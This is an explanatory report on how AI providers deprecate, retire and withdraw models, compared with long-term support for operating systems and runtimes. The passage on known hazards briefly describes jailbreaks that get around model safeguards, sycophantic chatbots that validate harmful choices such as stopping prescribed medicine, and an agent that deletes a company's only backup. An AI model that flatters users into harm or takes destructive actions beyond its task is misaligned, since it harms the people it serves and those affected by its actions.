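# Support periods, retirement notices and withdrawal of AI models with known hazards

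## What it means to retire an AI model

AI companies regularly retire their older models. Once a model is retired, its provider, the company that runs it, no longer serves it, and requests to it fail. Unlike an operating system whose support has ended, a retired model can no longer be used. Providers usually retire a model because a newer one has arrived and they want to reuse the old one's computers. Occasionally they retire one because it causes harm, and the timetable is then very different.

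The AI company Anthropic carried out a routine retirement of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn of 2026. On 30 September, a year and a day after the date in the model's name, it notified developers using the model that it would be retired on 30 November. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments and posts the retirement date on *Model deprecations*, a public list that also names a replacement, in this case Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model kept working for 61 days. After that, requests sent through the API, the interface that lets developers' programs use the model, returned a 404 ("not found") error.

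In those 61 days, a developer has to find which programs still call the old model, test the replacement on the same tasks, and change the model's name in the code. With luck, nothing else needs changing. Anthropic helps with the first step by letting customers export a record of their usage. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected more than 22,000 code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub to see what happens when developers don't finish in time. Often a feature stops working. Sometimes the program hides the failure. In one application, an error handler caught the error and substituted a constant answer, so the breed identifier returned "Golden Retriever" for every picture. Some developers learned of a retirement only from the 404 error, and Kim points out that an email warning fails when the account belongs to a contractor.

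Retiring a model affects many people who have no account with its provider, because they use the model through another company's product. In 2026, Make, a service for building automated workflows, warned its customers that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after 15 June (*Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*).

### Weights, snapshots and copies

When a provider retires an AI model, it switches off access to the model's weights, which are a set of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets these numbers, which are then stored in a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

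A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model whose weights do not change. The full name of the model in the example was claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, which ends with the snapshot's date. The shorter name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the user changing anything. For example, Google pointed its alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, so a program that used the alias changed models twice in four months while its code stayed the same. However, Anthropic dropped the dates from its names with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* treats the belief that such names are aliases as a common misconception.

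A snapshot fixes a model's weights but not the systems around them, such as the router that directs requests and the safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block harmful ones. Anthropic can change these systems without changing the weights, and warns that users may notice small differences in behaviour when it does. A provider can therefore sometimes respond to a problem without retiring the model.

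Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a hosted model, meaning it ran on the servers of its provider or of a cloud company. Users sent and received text over the internet and never held the weights. A developer can keep a copy of an old version of a software library and use it for years, even against advice, but a retired hosted model, as Kim puts it, "cannot be pinned and kept".

A hosted model can be switched off for everyone at once if every host agrees, but hosts usually don't coordinate. Anthropic's retirement dates cover the platforms that it operates itself, while partners such as Amazon's Bedrock service set their own. Heroku, a cloud platform, scheduled its end date for Claude Sonnet 4 for 7 October 2026, nearly four months after Anthropic had retired the model on its own API. GitHub (2026) dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from most of Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 September, four weeks before Anthropic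 had announced anything about retiring the model. Only a few companies hold a hosted model's weights, so if all of them stopped serving it, nobody else could run it unless the weights had been stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

A developer cannot fully withdraw an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. Sites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but copies on private disks and other sites survive. Bengio and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible for this reason. Fixes are also harder to distribute, because the developer can only publish an update and hope that people install it, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user.

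When a hosting service retires an open-weight model, only its hosted copy becomes unavailable. In July 2026, nine open-weight models on Heroku, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, reached their end date, after which requests for them would return an error, just as they do for a retired Claude model. But a Heroku customer who wanted to stay with DeepSeek V3.2 could download the same weights and run them elsewhere, provided they found hardware for a very large model. This protects businesses from sudden retirement, but it also makes a dangerous model hard to take out of circulation.

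Retiring a model is much easier to undo than letting people download it, because a provider cannot recall downloaded copies. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is out of service, could in principle return.

### Deprecation, retirement and withdrawal

Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be retired. The model still works until its retirement date, and the time between the announcement and that date is the notice period. OpenAI uses "deprecation" in the same way but calls retirement "shutdown". A deprecation does not always come with a retirement date. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 and still lists its retirement as "to be announced".

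Other companies use "deprecated" to mean "retired", which can mislead customers. In practice, customers can tell the two apart by checking whether the model still answers requests. When GitHub announced that it had "deprecated" six models in Copilot, it had already removed them from most of the product. Make told customers that Anthropic was "deprecating" two models on 15 June, but Anthropic had deprecated them in April and was retiring them on that date.

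Forced migration is any mechanism that moves users off a version whether or not they act, and failed requests are only one kind. In October 2026 Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google also announced that it would do the same with its Gemini 2.5 models from 1 December. *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026), from the developer news site Firerun, argues that a silent reroute is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an obvious error on the first day, while a reroute keeps returning answers from a different model at a different price. That seems right for a developer who watches the error log, but the Golden Retriever case suggests that plenty of shutdowns are silent too.

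The provider or host alone decides when to retire a model and what replaces it, usually for commercial reasons, and the process takes weeks or months. Withdrawal, by contrast, means removing a model because of a hazard, either by the provider's choice or under an order, and usually with little or no notice. OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", but the company does not define such concerns there or set a minimum for those cases. Withdrawal can be temporary. Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, the month it launched, but Anthropic now lists it as active again.

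### What counts as a known hazard

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard broadly, as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. By that definition, every capable model is a hazard. A known hazard is, more narrowly, a documented way in which a released model causes or enables harm. This excludes suspected hazards and flaws that the developer fixed before release. Three kinds of known hazard are common.

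One known hazard is a safeguard that users can get around. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as a carefully worded prompt that extracts instructions for building a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made their models more robust against jailbreaks but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. A rule that withdrew every model with a jailbreak would therefore leave very few in service, so the existence of one is a weak reason for withdrawal. How easily the jailbreak works and what the attacker gets from it matter more.

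Some models harm people who use them in good faith. Researchers call one such pattern sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or validate users even when that means giving them inaccurate or harmful information. For example, a chatbot might warmly congratulate a user who says they plan to stop taking prescribed medicine. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also had some of the most devoted users of any model. This kind of hazard is awkward to act on partly because users can be so attached to the model, but also because there is no attacker to block and the person at risk may be the least likely to complain.

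The remaining kind is reckless action by an agent, a model that uses tools and carries out tasks with little or no human oversight. An agent told to free up space on a company's server might delete the only backup. Nobody asked for anything harmful, but the damage can affect people who never used the model, and it can happen faster than a person reading along could step in.

### Why most retirements have nothing to do with a hazard

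Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. To answer requests promptly, a provider has to keep a model's weights loaded on expensive chips, which leaves fewer chips for newer models. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026, when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users. Anthropic and OpenAI also mention safety, introducing their retirement lists by saying that they retire older models as they launch "safer and more capable" ones.

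How providers treat retiring models is better evidence of why they retire them than their wording is. Anthropic kept serving Claude Sonnet 4.5 for two months after deciding to retire it, which would be strange if it considered the model dangerous. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. That offer would make very little sense if OpenAI were retiring the model because it was dangerous rather than because of the cost of the machines.

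So a model's retirement date is almost no evidence of whether it is hazardous. Developers may retire a harmless model because few people use it, and keep offering one with a serious known hazard because it is new and popular. A fixed schedule will eventually remove hazardous models along with the rest, but not because they are hazardous. Anthropic even counts safety-related risks among the downsides of retirement, along with researchers' loss of models they were studying or comparing.

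### Four questions and four positions

The disagreements about all this come down to four questions:

- How long should a provider support a model? Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months, while operating systems and programming-language runtimes commonly get years of security fixes on published dates.
- How much notice should users get before a retirement? Sixty days is plenty for changing one name in a program and may be hopeless for an organisation that has to re-test everything built on the model.
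- Who may force users off a model when a hazard is known: the provider, a public authority, or no one without the user's consent?
- What can anyone do about copies of an open-weight model that are already on other people's machines?

People who defend short lifecycles set by the provider argue that old models tie up scarce computing power and that moving everyone to newer, usually safer models benefits both users and the company. Supporters of guaranteed support periods want providers to promise a minimum life for each model, as suppliers of long-term support software do, so that customers can plan around it. Those who want old models kept available point to researchers who need them to repeat earlier work and to users who are attached to a particular model. They want providers to keep offering some form of access after most users have moved on. Advocates of compulsory withdrawal argue that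 when a hazard is serious enough, a public authority should be able to order a model out of service immediately, whatever the provider has promised its customers.

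## How AI providers retire models today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that they develop themselves. Microsoft (through Foundry) and Amazon (through Bedrock) also sell access to other developers' models, and both set their own retirement rules. Bedrock has two sets of rules, one in Amazon's *Model lifecycle* for models launched on or after 7 September 2026 and one in its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* for earlier models. Google also has separate rules for its two services, the Gemini API and Google Cloud. In December 2025, *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese edition of Google's deprecation list for the Gemini API, gave an "earliest" shutdown month for each current model.

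### What the providers promise

| Service | Stages | Minimum notice | End date known at launch | Ways to stay longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active, Deprecated, Shutdown | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | None | Dedicated capacity, in some cases |
| Anthropic | Active, Legacy, Deprecated, Retired | 60 days for publicly released models | "Not sooner than" a date about a year after release | None listed |
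| Google (Gemini API) | Deprecated, then shut down or rerouted | None stated for stable models | "Earliest" month, a year after release (as of December 2025) | None listed |
| Google Cloud | Stable, Retired | None stated | Usually none; Google sets a date once the next stable version is out | None listed |
| Microsoft Foundry | Preview, Generally Available, Legacy, Deprecated, Retired | 60 days; 30 days for previews | A fixed date, nominally 18 months after launch | None |
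| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | Active, Legacy, End-of-Life | 6 months for most models; 45 days for the rest | "No sooner than" date, for some models | Private arrangement with the developer |

A generally available model is one the provider considers ready for production use, while a preview is an early release that it may change or drop. OpenAI's specialised variants include its Codex models for programming and its deep research models. Stage names don't match across companies. AWS uses "Legacy" for what OpenAI and Anthropic call "Deprecated". Anthropic also has a Legacy stage, but models in it have no retirement date yet.

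A minimum life and a minimum notice period protect customers at different times. Anthropic customers can always count on a model for the rest of its first year or for 60 days, whichever is longer. OpenAI customers can count on six months, however old the model is. Anthropic's promise is therefore better for the first six months of a model's life, when developers are choosing what to build on, and OpenAI's is better after that, when they have running software that could break. For models launched before September 2026, AWS promised both at least 12 months on Bedrock and at least six months' notice, which is better than either company's promise.

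Microsoft sets a model's retirement date on launch day, so in a sense its customers get 18 months' notice, but it doesn't name the official replacement until 90 to 120 days before retirement. It waits because an earlier choice might no longer be the best model by the time customers migrate. That is reasonable given how quickly new models arrive, but customers know when they will have to move long before they know what to test. Those who reserve dedicated capacity may have only about 30 days with the replacement in their own region.

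Customers can buy little extra time with a retiring model. OpenAI refers those who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date to its sales team, and Microsoft refuses extensions. AWS offers "public extended access" to older models, but this is only the second half of the six-month notice period, and the model's developer can raise the price during it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it runs from 8 January to 8 April 2027.

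The French developer Mistral has terms much like OpenAI's. Its *Model lifecycle policy* sets six months' notice for generally available models and one month's notice for previews and for other companies' models that Mistral hosts. Mistral announces a deprecation as soon as a replacement is available, even if the replacement is only a preview.

### What the providers have done

Anthropic has kept to its written terms. Every notice on its list ran for at least 60 days, and every retired Claude model with a date in its name lasted at least a year. Google's practice is harder to follow, partly because it often reroutes a model's traffic instead of shutting the model down. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists the most recent cases.

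| Model | Start | Notice given | End | Notice (days) | Life (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 21 Jan 2025 | 21 Jul 2025 | 181 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 Mar 2024 | 19 Feb 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 60 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 | 12 |
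| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 | 15 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 | 103 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 | 17 |
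| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 14 | 2 |

The lifespans of Claude and GPT models start on the date in the snapshot's name, which can be slightly earlier than the release date. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 is dated 1 October 2025, but Anthropic seems to count its first year from 15 October. When Google reroutes a model's name to another model, the original model's lifespan ends that day.

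Anthropic gave about six months' notice for four models in the first half of 2025, and between 60 and 62 days for every model whose retirement date it has announced in 2026. The longer notices may have been the exception, because Anthropic gave only 63 days for its Claude 1 models in 2024. Customers also have little reason to expect support much beyond the first year, since Anthropic retired both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after the date in their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 is still active, but its "not sooner than" retirement date passed in October 2026, so its users can now rely only on Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice.

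OpenAI's notice of 14 October 2026 is harder to reconcile with its policy. OpenAI gave three months' notice for five snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. These appear to be generally available models, for which it promises at least six months. Its deprecation page doesn't give a reason or invoke the exception for safety and compliance, though OpenAI may have explained the decision in emails to customers. It wasn't shortening every notice, because two weeks earlier it had given six months for GPT-5.1 and for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it lists as an example of a variant entitled to only three. An urgent hazard seems unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI is keeping the models available for another three months. At most, the notice suggests that the six-month minimum is less firm than it looks.

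At other times OpenAI has given more notice than its policy requires. GPT-5.5-Cyber-Preview got 88 days, when the policy required only two weeks. But without a minimum lifespan, a model can still be short-lived even if the notice is long. The image model GPT-Image-2 dates from April 2026 and will shut down in February 2027, less than ten months later.

Google's record is the most erratic. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price that was to last until 31 December. On 8 October, 56 days after the release, Google announced in a single release-notes entry that it was deprecating the model and rerouting its traffic. The same day, it rerouted traffic from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it had recommended as a replacement for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June, so developers who followed its recommendation were on a third model by October.

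A rule change at Google Cloud may help to explain this. Google Cloud used to set a retirement date when it released a stable model. By May 2026, it was announcing a date only once the next stable version had come out. That ties a model's lifespan to the pace of Google's releases, and Google released new Flash models on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. The rule doesn't formally apply to the Gemini API, but the pattern there is similar. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a successor 20 days after its release.

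Google's assurances have been short-lived as well. On 18 September it told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them "until further notice". Releasebot records that 45 days later Google gave users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 29 days' notice before shutting the models down. Google had, however, listed June 2026 as the earliest shutdown month for both models, and they outlasted that by five months. It also postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, due on 2 October 2026, to 15 March 2027, but announced the change only 18 days before the original date, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

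The hosts' records don't quite match their policies either. In June 2026 Microsoft listed a life of about 12 months, not 18, for every generally available GPT model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. This breaks no promise, because Microsoft's policy allows for developers that set a shorter life, but buyers of new OpenAI models no longer get 18 months. A year was also the typical figure in Microsoft's November 2025 policy. AWS promises at least six months' notice, but it gave between 31 and 43 days for several old Claude models in regions such as Mumbai, São Paulo and central Canada. It had already announced the retirement of one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, in its main regions in March, so customers elsewhere had some warning.

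### How providers move users off a model

The most abrupt way to force migration is to make requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic, Mistral and Google Cloud return a 404 error, which a mistyped model name can also cause. Microsoft returns a 410 error ("Gone"), which indicates that the removal was deliberate. GitHub (2026) gave only 29 days' notice before closing GitHub Models, a service for trying out and calling models from several developers, but it scheduled two brownouts (short planned outages) a week apart in the final two weeks. Requests fail during a brownout and work again afterwards, so a team that missed the announcement finds out while it still has time to act.

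Access can also end before the published retirement date. Once a model enters Legacy status on Bedrock, AWS closes it to new customers and may cut off existing ones after 15 days of inactivity. A program that uses the model only for a monthly report could lose access after its first 15 idle days, with more than five months of the notice period left.

Automatic upgrades avoid an outage when a model retires. On Microsoft's standard deployments, a customer can choose to upgrade as soon as Microsoft sets a new default version, to upgrade only when the current version retires, or never to upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement. Customers with reserved capacity have to migrate manually. Customers using a preview model can't refuse when Microsoft upgrades them to the model's successor or ends the deployment. AWS doesn't migrate any customers automatically.

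An upgrade can move customers to a model that they had no chance to test under the same conditions. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1 in eight regions. GPT-5.1 had not been available as a standard deployment anywhere before that day. Customers could have tested it through Microsoft's global service, but that service may run requests in other regions.

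Customers cannot decline when Google reroutes their requests to a newer model. The replacement may be a different class of model. Since 1 December, for example, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some programs may stop working after this reroute, because Gemini 3.8 Flash no longer accepts some settings that Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The move from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon should be smoother, since both take the same requests and cost the same per token, the unit of text by which providers charge. But Carbon can use more tokens on a hard problem before it answers, so Google's notes on Releasebot include a warning that bills and waiting times may rise.

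When a provider points an alias to a different model, the effect is much the same, except that the developer chose a name that the provider could reassign. Mistral lets developers request the latest Mistral Medium of any generation, the latest version of Mistral Medium 3, or exactly version 3.5. Only the last option stays fixed, and Mistral warns that the others can bring silent changes in behaviour and price.

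Even ordinary model names work like aliases at DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. DeepSeek pointed the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner to its V3.2 model in December 2025. On 24 April 2026 it announced that both names would stop working three months later, but by then they pointed to a newer model, V4-Flash. Customers got three months' notice that the names were ending but, as far as the change log shows, no notice that the model behind them had changed. DeepSeek (2026) also kept the name V4-Pro when it released the final version of that model.

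Retirement is hardest on customers who have fine-tuned a model, meaning that they have trained it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with its base model, so a company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini will lose its version on 14 January 2027. The company can't simply repeat the work on a newer model, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. The platform stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Microsoft gives customers much longer and will serve fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini until 14 October 2027, a year after the date it set for retiring the base models.

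### One model, several end dates

Because each host keeps its own schedule, "when does this model retire?" often has no single answer.

| Model | Developer's own API | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Jan 2027 | 14 Oct 2026 | |
| GPT-5 | 11 Dec 2026 | 6 Feb 2027 | |
| o3 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 Oct 2026 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2026 | 19 Oct 2026 | 8 Jan 2027 |
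| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Nov 2026 | 19 Oct 2026 | 8 Apr 2027 |

The Foundry dates come from Microsoft's schedule of June 2026. Sometimes the developer keeps a model longer, and sometimes the host does. GPT-4.1 has a third date because Microsoft lists it until 14 October 2027 in Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies, a year longer than in its commercial cloud. The two Claude dates on Foundry are odd because Anthropic counts Foundry among the platforms that follow Anthropic's schedule.

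A model can remain available on one platform long after it is retired on another. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3 from its own API in July 2025, but AWS scheduled its retirement in central Canada for 27 November 2026, sixteen months later. Timetables can also differ within a single company. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model on 16 November 2026, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began rerouting requests for it.

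A reseller can also drop a model before the developer's "not sooner than" date. The German IT company T-Systems, which resells access to models from several developers, lists 30 November 2026 as the end date for Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 in its *Scheduled for Retirement*. Anthropic has promised to keep all three until at least June 2027.

With this many dates, it makes sense for software to check them. OpenAI's API provides a list of models with an optional field called shutdown_date. A developer could check this field every night and raise an alarm when a model in use has fewer than, say, 90 days left. That would also protect teams that never receive the warning email. AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle* documents similar fields for the start of the Legacy period, the start of higher pricing and the end of life.

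Microsoft's API also lets programs check a model's status, but it uses different terms from the documentation. A model that the documentation calls "Deprecated", which still works, has the status "Deprecating" in the API, where "Deprecated" means the model has already been retired. A program that waits for "Deprecated" as an early warning will therefore see it only after the model has stopped working. DeepSeek has used a cruder but probably more reliable method, serving an experimental version of V3.2 from a web address that included the words "expires on" and the date.

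None of these fields gives the reason for a retirement, so a program can't tell a routine one from a withdrawal over a hazard.

### What the policies leave out about hazards

The notice periods depend on how finished a model is and what kind of product it is, not on how dangerous it is. The lifecycle policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and Mistral don't set different timetables for different levels of severity, such as a day for a critical hazard and a month for a moderate one.

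The safety exception in OpenAI's notice policy allows the company to shut down a model with a known hazard sooner, but never requires it to. Microsoft's policy is similar. If a model has compliance or security issues, Microsoft may carry out an "emergency retirement with shortened notice", and it refers customers to the Azure terms of service for details. The word "security" covers a model that leaks data or helps hackers, but it is much less clear that it covers a chatbot that encourages a user to stop taking their medicine.

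AWS's lifecycle rules have no general safety exception. Only GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock has one, because it follows OpenAI's terms. For other models the position is unclear. For example, Anthropic stopped serving Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, but AWS customers can use it until January 2027. The AWS rules don't settle who would switch it off, or how quickly, if Anthropic discovered a serious hazard in it before then. The two companies may well have agreed on this privately, but customers who haven't seen the agreement can't plan around it.

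Anthropic's 60-day minimum notice period covers only retirement, though its wording seems the firmest of the group because it has no safety exception. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was temporary, so no notice was due, even to a customer whose product stopped working.

The policies also barely cover repairs. Several providers call their models "supported", but none commits to fixing a known hazard while a model remains in service. In Anthropic's Legacy stage, a model stays available but "will no longer receive updates". Microsoft patches the runtime, the software that runs a model, against security vulnerabilities, but it assures customers that these patches don't affect the model's outputs, so they can't correct harmful behaviour. Mistral rules out silent updates to its generally available models. This protects developers, whose products can break after an unannounced change,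 but it also means that Mistral can't quietly fix harmful behaviour in a model that people are already using.

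## Long-term support in operating systems, runtimes and enterprise software

Suppliers of operating systems promise to keep repairing an old version after a newer one arrives, a commitment that the model policies barely mention. Its strongest form is long-term support (LTS), under which a release gets security fixes for years while its behaviour otherwise stays the same.

When support ends, the supplier stops sending fixes but the software keeps working. Windows 10 computers still ran after Microsoft ended standard support on 14 October 2025. The danger grows slowly, as attackers find flaws that the supplier will not fix. When a hosted model is retired, attackers can no longer exploit it, but every program that depends on it fails on the same day. Five years of service for a model is also a very different promise from five years of support for an operating system, because it ties up expensive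 chips the whole time.

### The parts of the promise

A business that installs an LTS release wants its own programs to keep working. Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system to businesses, tries to preserve "binary compatibility" within each major version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), so a program that runs on an early release of RHEL 9 should run unchanged on a later one. Red Hat holds major new features for RHEL 10. However, it may break compatibility within a version to fix a critical security flaw.

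Suppliers repair old versions by backporting, which means adapting a fix from the newest version to an older one. Suppose the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, doesn't check the length of incoming messages, so an attacker can crash a computer by sending one that is too long. A programmer adds a check to the newest kernel. A maintainer copies that change into an older kernel, adjusts it to fit the older code, tests it and publishes it as a small update. Users of the old kernel get the check without the thousands of other changes that separate the two versions. A model's weights contain no such line of code to correct, so backporting has no obvious counterpart for models.

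Backporting gets harder as the old and new code drift apart, and suppliers don't attempt it for every flaw. Kernel maintainers apply only important fixes to their "longterm" versions, according to *Active kernel releases*, the project's public schedule. Red Hat uses a cut-off of 7 out of 10 on a common severity scale. In a farewell note quoted by the kernel developer Thorsten Leemhuis, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counted 983 publicly listed vulnerabilities still in kernel 4.19 when it reached the end of its life in December 2024. Many of these were probably minor, because the kernel project lists vulnerabilities very freely, but the count shows that a supported product can contain many known flaws.

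Suppliers usually publish an end date when they release the product. When Canonical released Ubuntu 26.04 LTS, its version of Linux, in April 2026, its *Ubuntu release cycle* listed May 2031 as the end of standard security maintenance. Other end dates are provisional. A new longterm Linux kernel usually starts with a projected life of only two years, which the maintainers extend if enough companies help maintain it. In 2026 they moved the end of support for kernel 6.12 from December 2026 to December 2028 after discussions with companies, according to It's FOSS's *Your Linux LTS Kernel Will Be Supported Longer Than You Thought*. The kernel's first end date is much like Anthropic's "not sooner than" date, except that the kernel maintainers often add years to it.

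Suppliers who change an end date usually move it later. The best-known exception is CentOS Linux 8, a free equivalent of RHEL. In December 2020 its sponsor, Red Hat, moved the end of support from 2029 to the end of 2021, so users who had expected ten years of fixes got little more than two.

A new long-term support (LTS) version normally comes out long before support for the old one ends. The overlap equals the support period minus the time between releases. Canonical releases an LTS version of Ubuntu every two years and supports each one for about five, so users have about three years to upgrade. For example, Ubuntu 26.04 came out in April 2026, 37 months before standard support for Ubuntu 24.04 ends in May 2029. Users can also skip a version, because support for Ubuntu 22.04 lasts until May 2027, 13 months after the release of 26.04.

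The kernel's overlap is about as long. Version 6.18 came out on 30 November 2025, and the maintainers expect to support version 6.12 until December 2028, about 36 months later. But they expect to stop supporting 6.18 in the same month, so a user who moves from 6.12 to 6.18 gains newer features but no extra support time. By comparison, Google rerouted traffic from Gemini 3.7 Flash 36 days after its successor came out.

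### How long suppliers support their products

Support periods vary widely even among products that businesses rely on every day. The table includes runtimes such as Python, Node.js and .NET, which programs written in particular languages need in order to run. Kubernetes runs programs across many servers, and SAP ERP 6.0 handles a company's accounts, orders and payroll. Red Hat and SAP customers pay for both standard support and extensions.

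| Product | Released | Standard support ends | Length | Paid extension from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 10 | Jul 2015 | Oct 2025 | 10 years | Up to 3 years for organisations, 1 for consumers |
| Ubuntu 26.04 LTS | Apr 2026 | May 2031 | 5 years | To May 2036, then to May 2041 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | May 2025 | May 2035 | 10 years | 4 years on the last minor release, then year by year |
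| Linux kernel 6.18 | Nov 2025 | Dec 2028 (projected) | 3 years | None |
| Python 3.14 | Oct 2025 | Oct 2030 | 5 years | None |
| Node.js 24 | May 2025 | Apr 2028 | 3 years | None |
| .NET 10 | Nov 2025 | Nov 2028 | 3 years | None |
| Kubernetes 1.35 | Dec 2025 | Feb 2027 | 14 months | None |
| SAP ERP 6.0 | 2006 | Dec 2027 | 21 years | To Dec 2030 |

Each Kubernetes version is supported for 14 months, as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available. A fast-moving project can therefore have a short lifecycle and still be essential to many businesses. Unlike users of a retired Claude model, however, a company can keep running an expired Kubernetes version while it prepares the upgrade.

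Vendors have a good record of keeping their longest support promises. Red Hat released RHEL 5 in March 2007, maintained it until March 2017 and sold extended fixes until November 2020, according to endoflife.date's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux*, a community list of support dates. In October 2014 SAP extended mainstream maintenance of its older business suite from 2020 to 2025, and in February 2020 it extended maintenance again, to the end of 2027. The suite's replacement, S/4HANA, had been on sale since 2015, but moving a large company's accounts to a new system can take years, and SAP's customers were evidently moving too slowly to meet the 2025 date.

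When code is open, other companies can continue to support it after the original developer stops. FOSS Force (2026) points out that the Linux kernel project's end-of-support dates matter little to most business users, because companies such as Red Hat and SUSE have been maintaining officially expired kernels for decades. SUSE plans to support version 16 of its enterprise Linux for up to 16 years. Only the few companies that hold a closed AI model's weights could offer a similar service for that model.

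Most users prefer long-term support (LTS) releases when they have the choice. Canonical also releases Ubuntu versions every six months with only nine months of updates, but its *Ubuntu releases* puts the LTS share at an estimated 95% of all installations. Red Hat, which sells software with long support periods, has argued that short lifecycles force customers into more testing and recertification.

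Red Hat hasn't extended its ten-year support promise to RHEL AI, its platform for running AI models. It expects customers to upgrade "in a timely fashion" to the most current supported version, and it focuses fixes on the latest versions. Because the platform is ordinary software, Red Hat could backport fixes to older versions. Its policy suggests that the field's rapid pace shortens support periods, independently of any difficulty in repairing models.

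### Python 2: a postponed end

Python's developers released Python 3 in December 2008. They deliberately made it incompatible with Python 2, for instance by changing how programs handle text, so most existing programs needed editing. They released Python 2.7, the last version of Python 2, in July 2010 and planned to support it until 2015. In 2014, with many users still unable to move to Python 3, they postponed the end of support to 2020. Support ended as rescheduled on 1 January 2020, and a final release with the last fixes followed in April.

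Migration from Python 2 was uneven despite the longer notice. In the annual survey by the Python Software Foundation and the software company JetBrains, a quarter of respondents still mainly used Python 2 in 2017, nine years after Python 3 came out, but only 10% did by 2019. Widely used libraries dropped Python 2 in those years, including the web framework Django from its December 2017 release and the numerical library NumPy in 2019. Developers had to switch to get new versions of these libraries, which probably led more of them to migrate than the official end-of-support date did.

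Python 2 still runs on any computer that has a copy, and Red Hat kept fixing it for some customers until 2024. The end date let users know when free fixes would stop and gave the rest of the Python community a common time to move on. It's hard to say whether users needed the five-year extension or simply used the time they had. The postponement may also have led some of them to doubt the next deadline.

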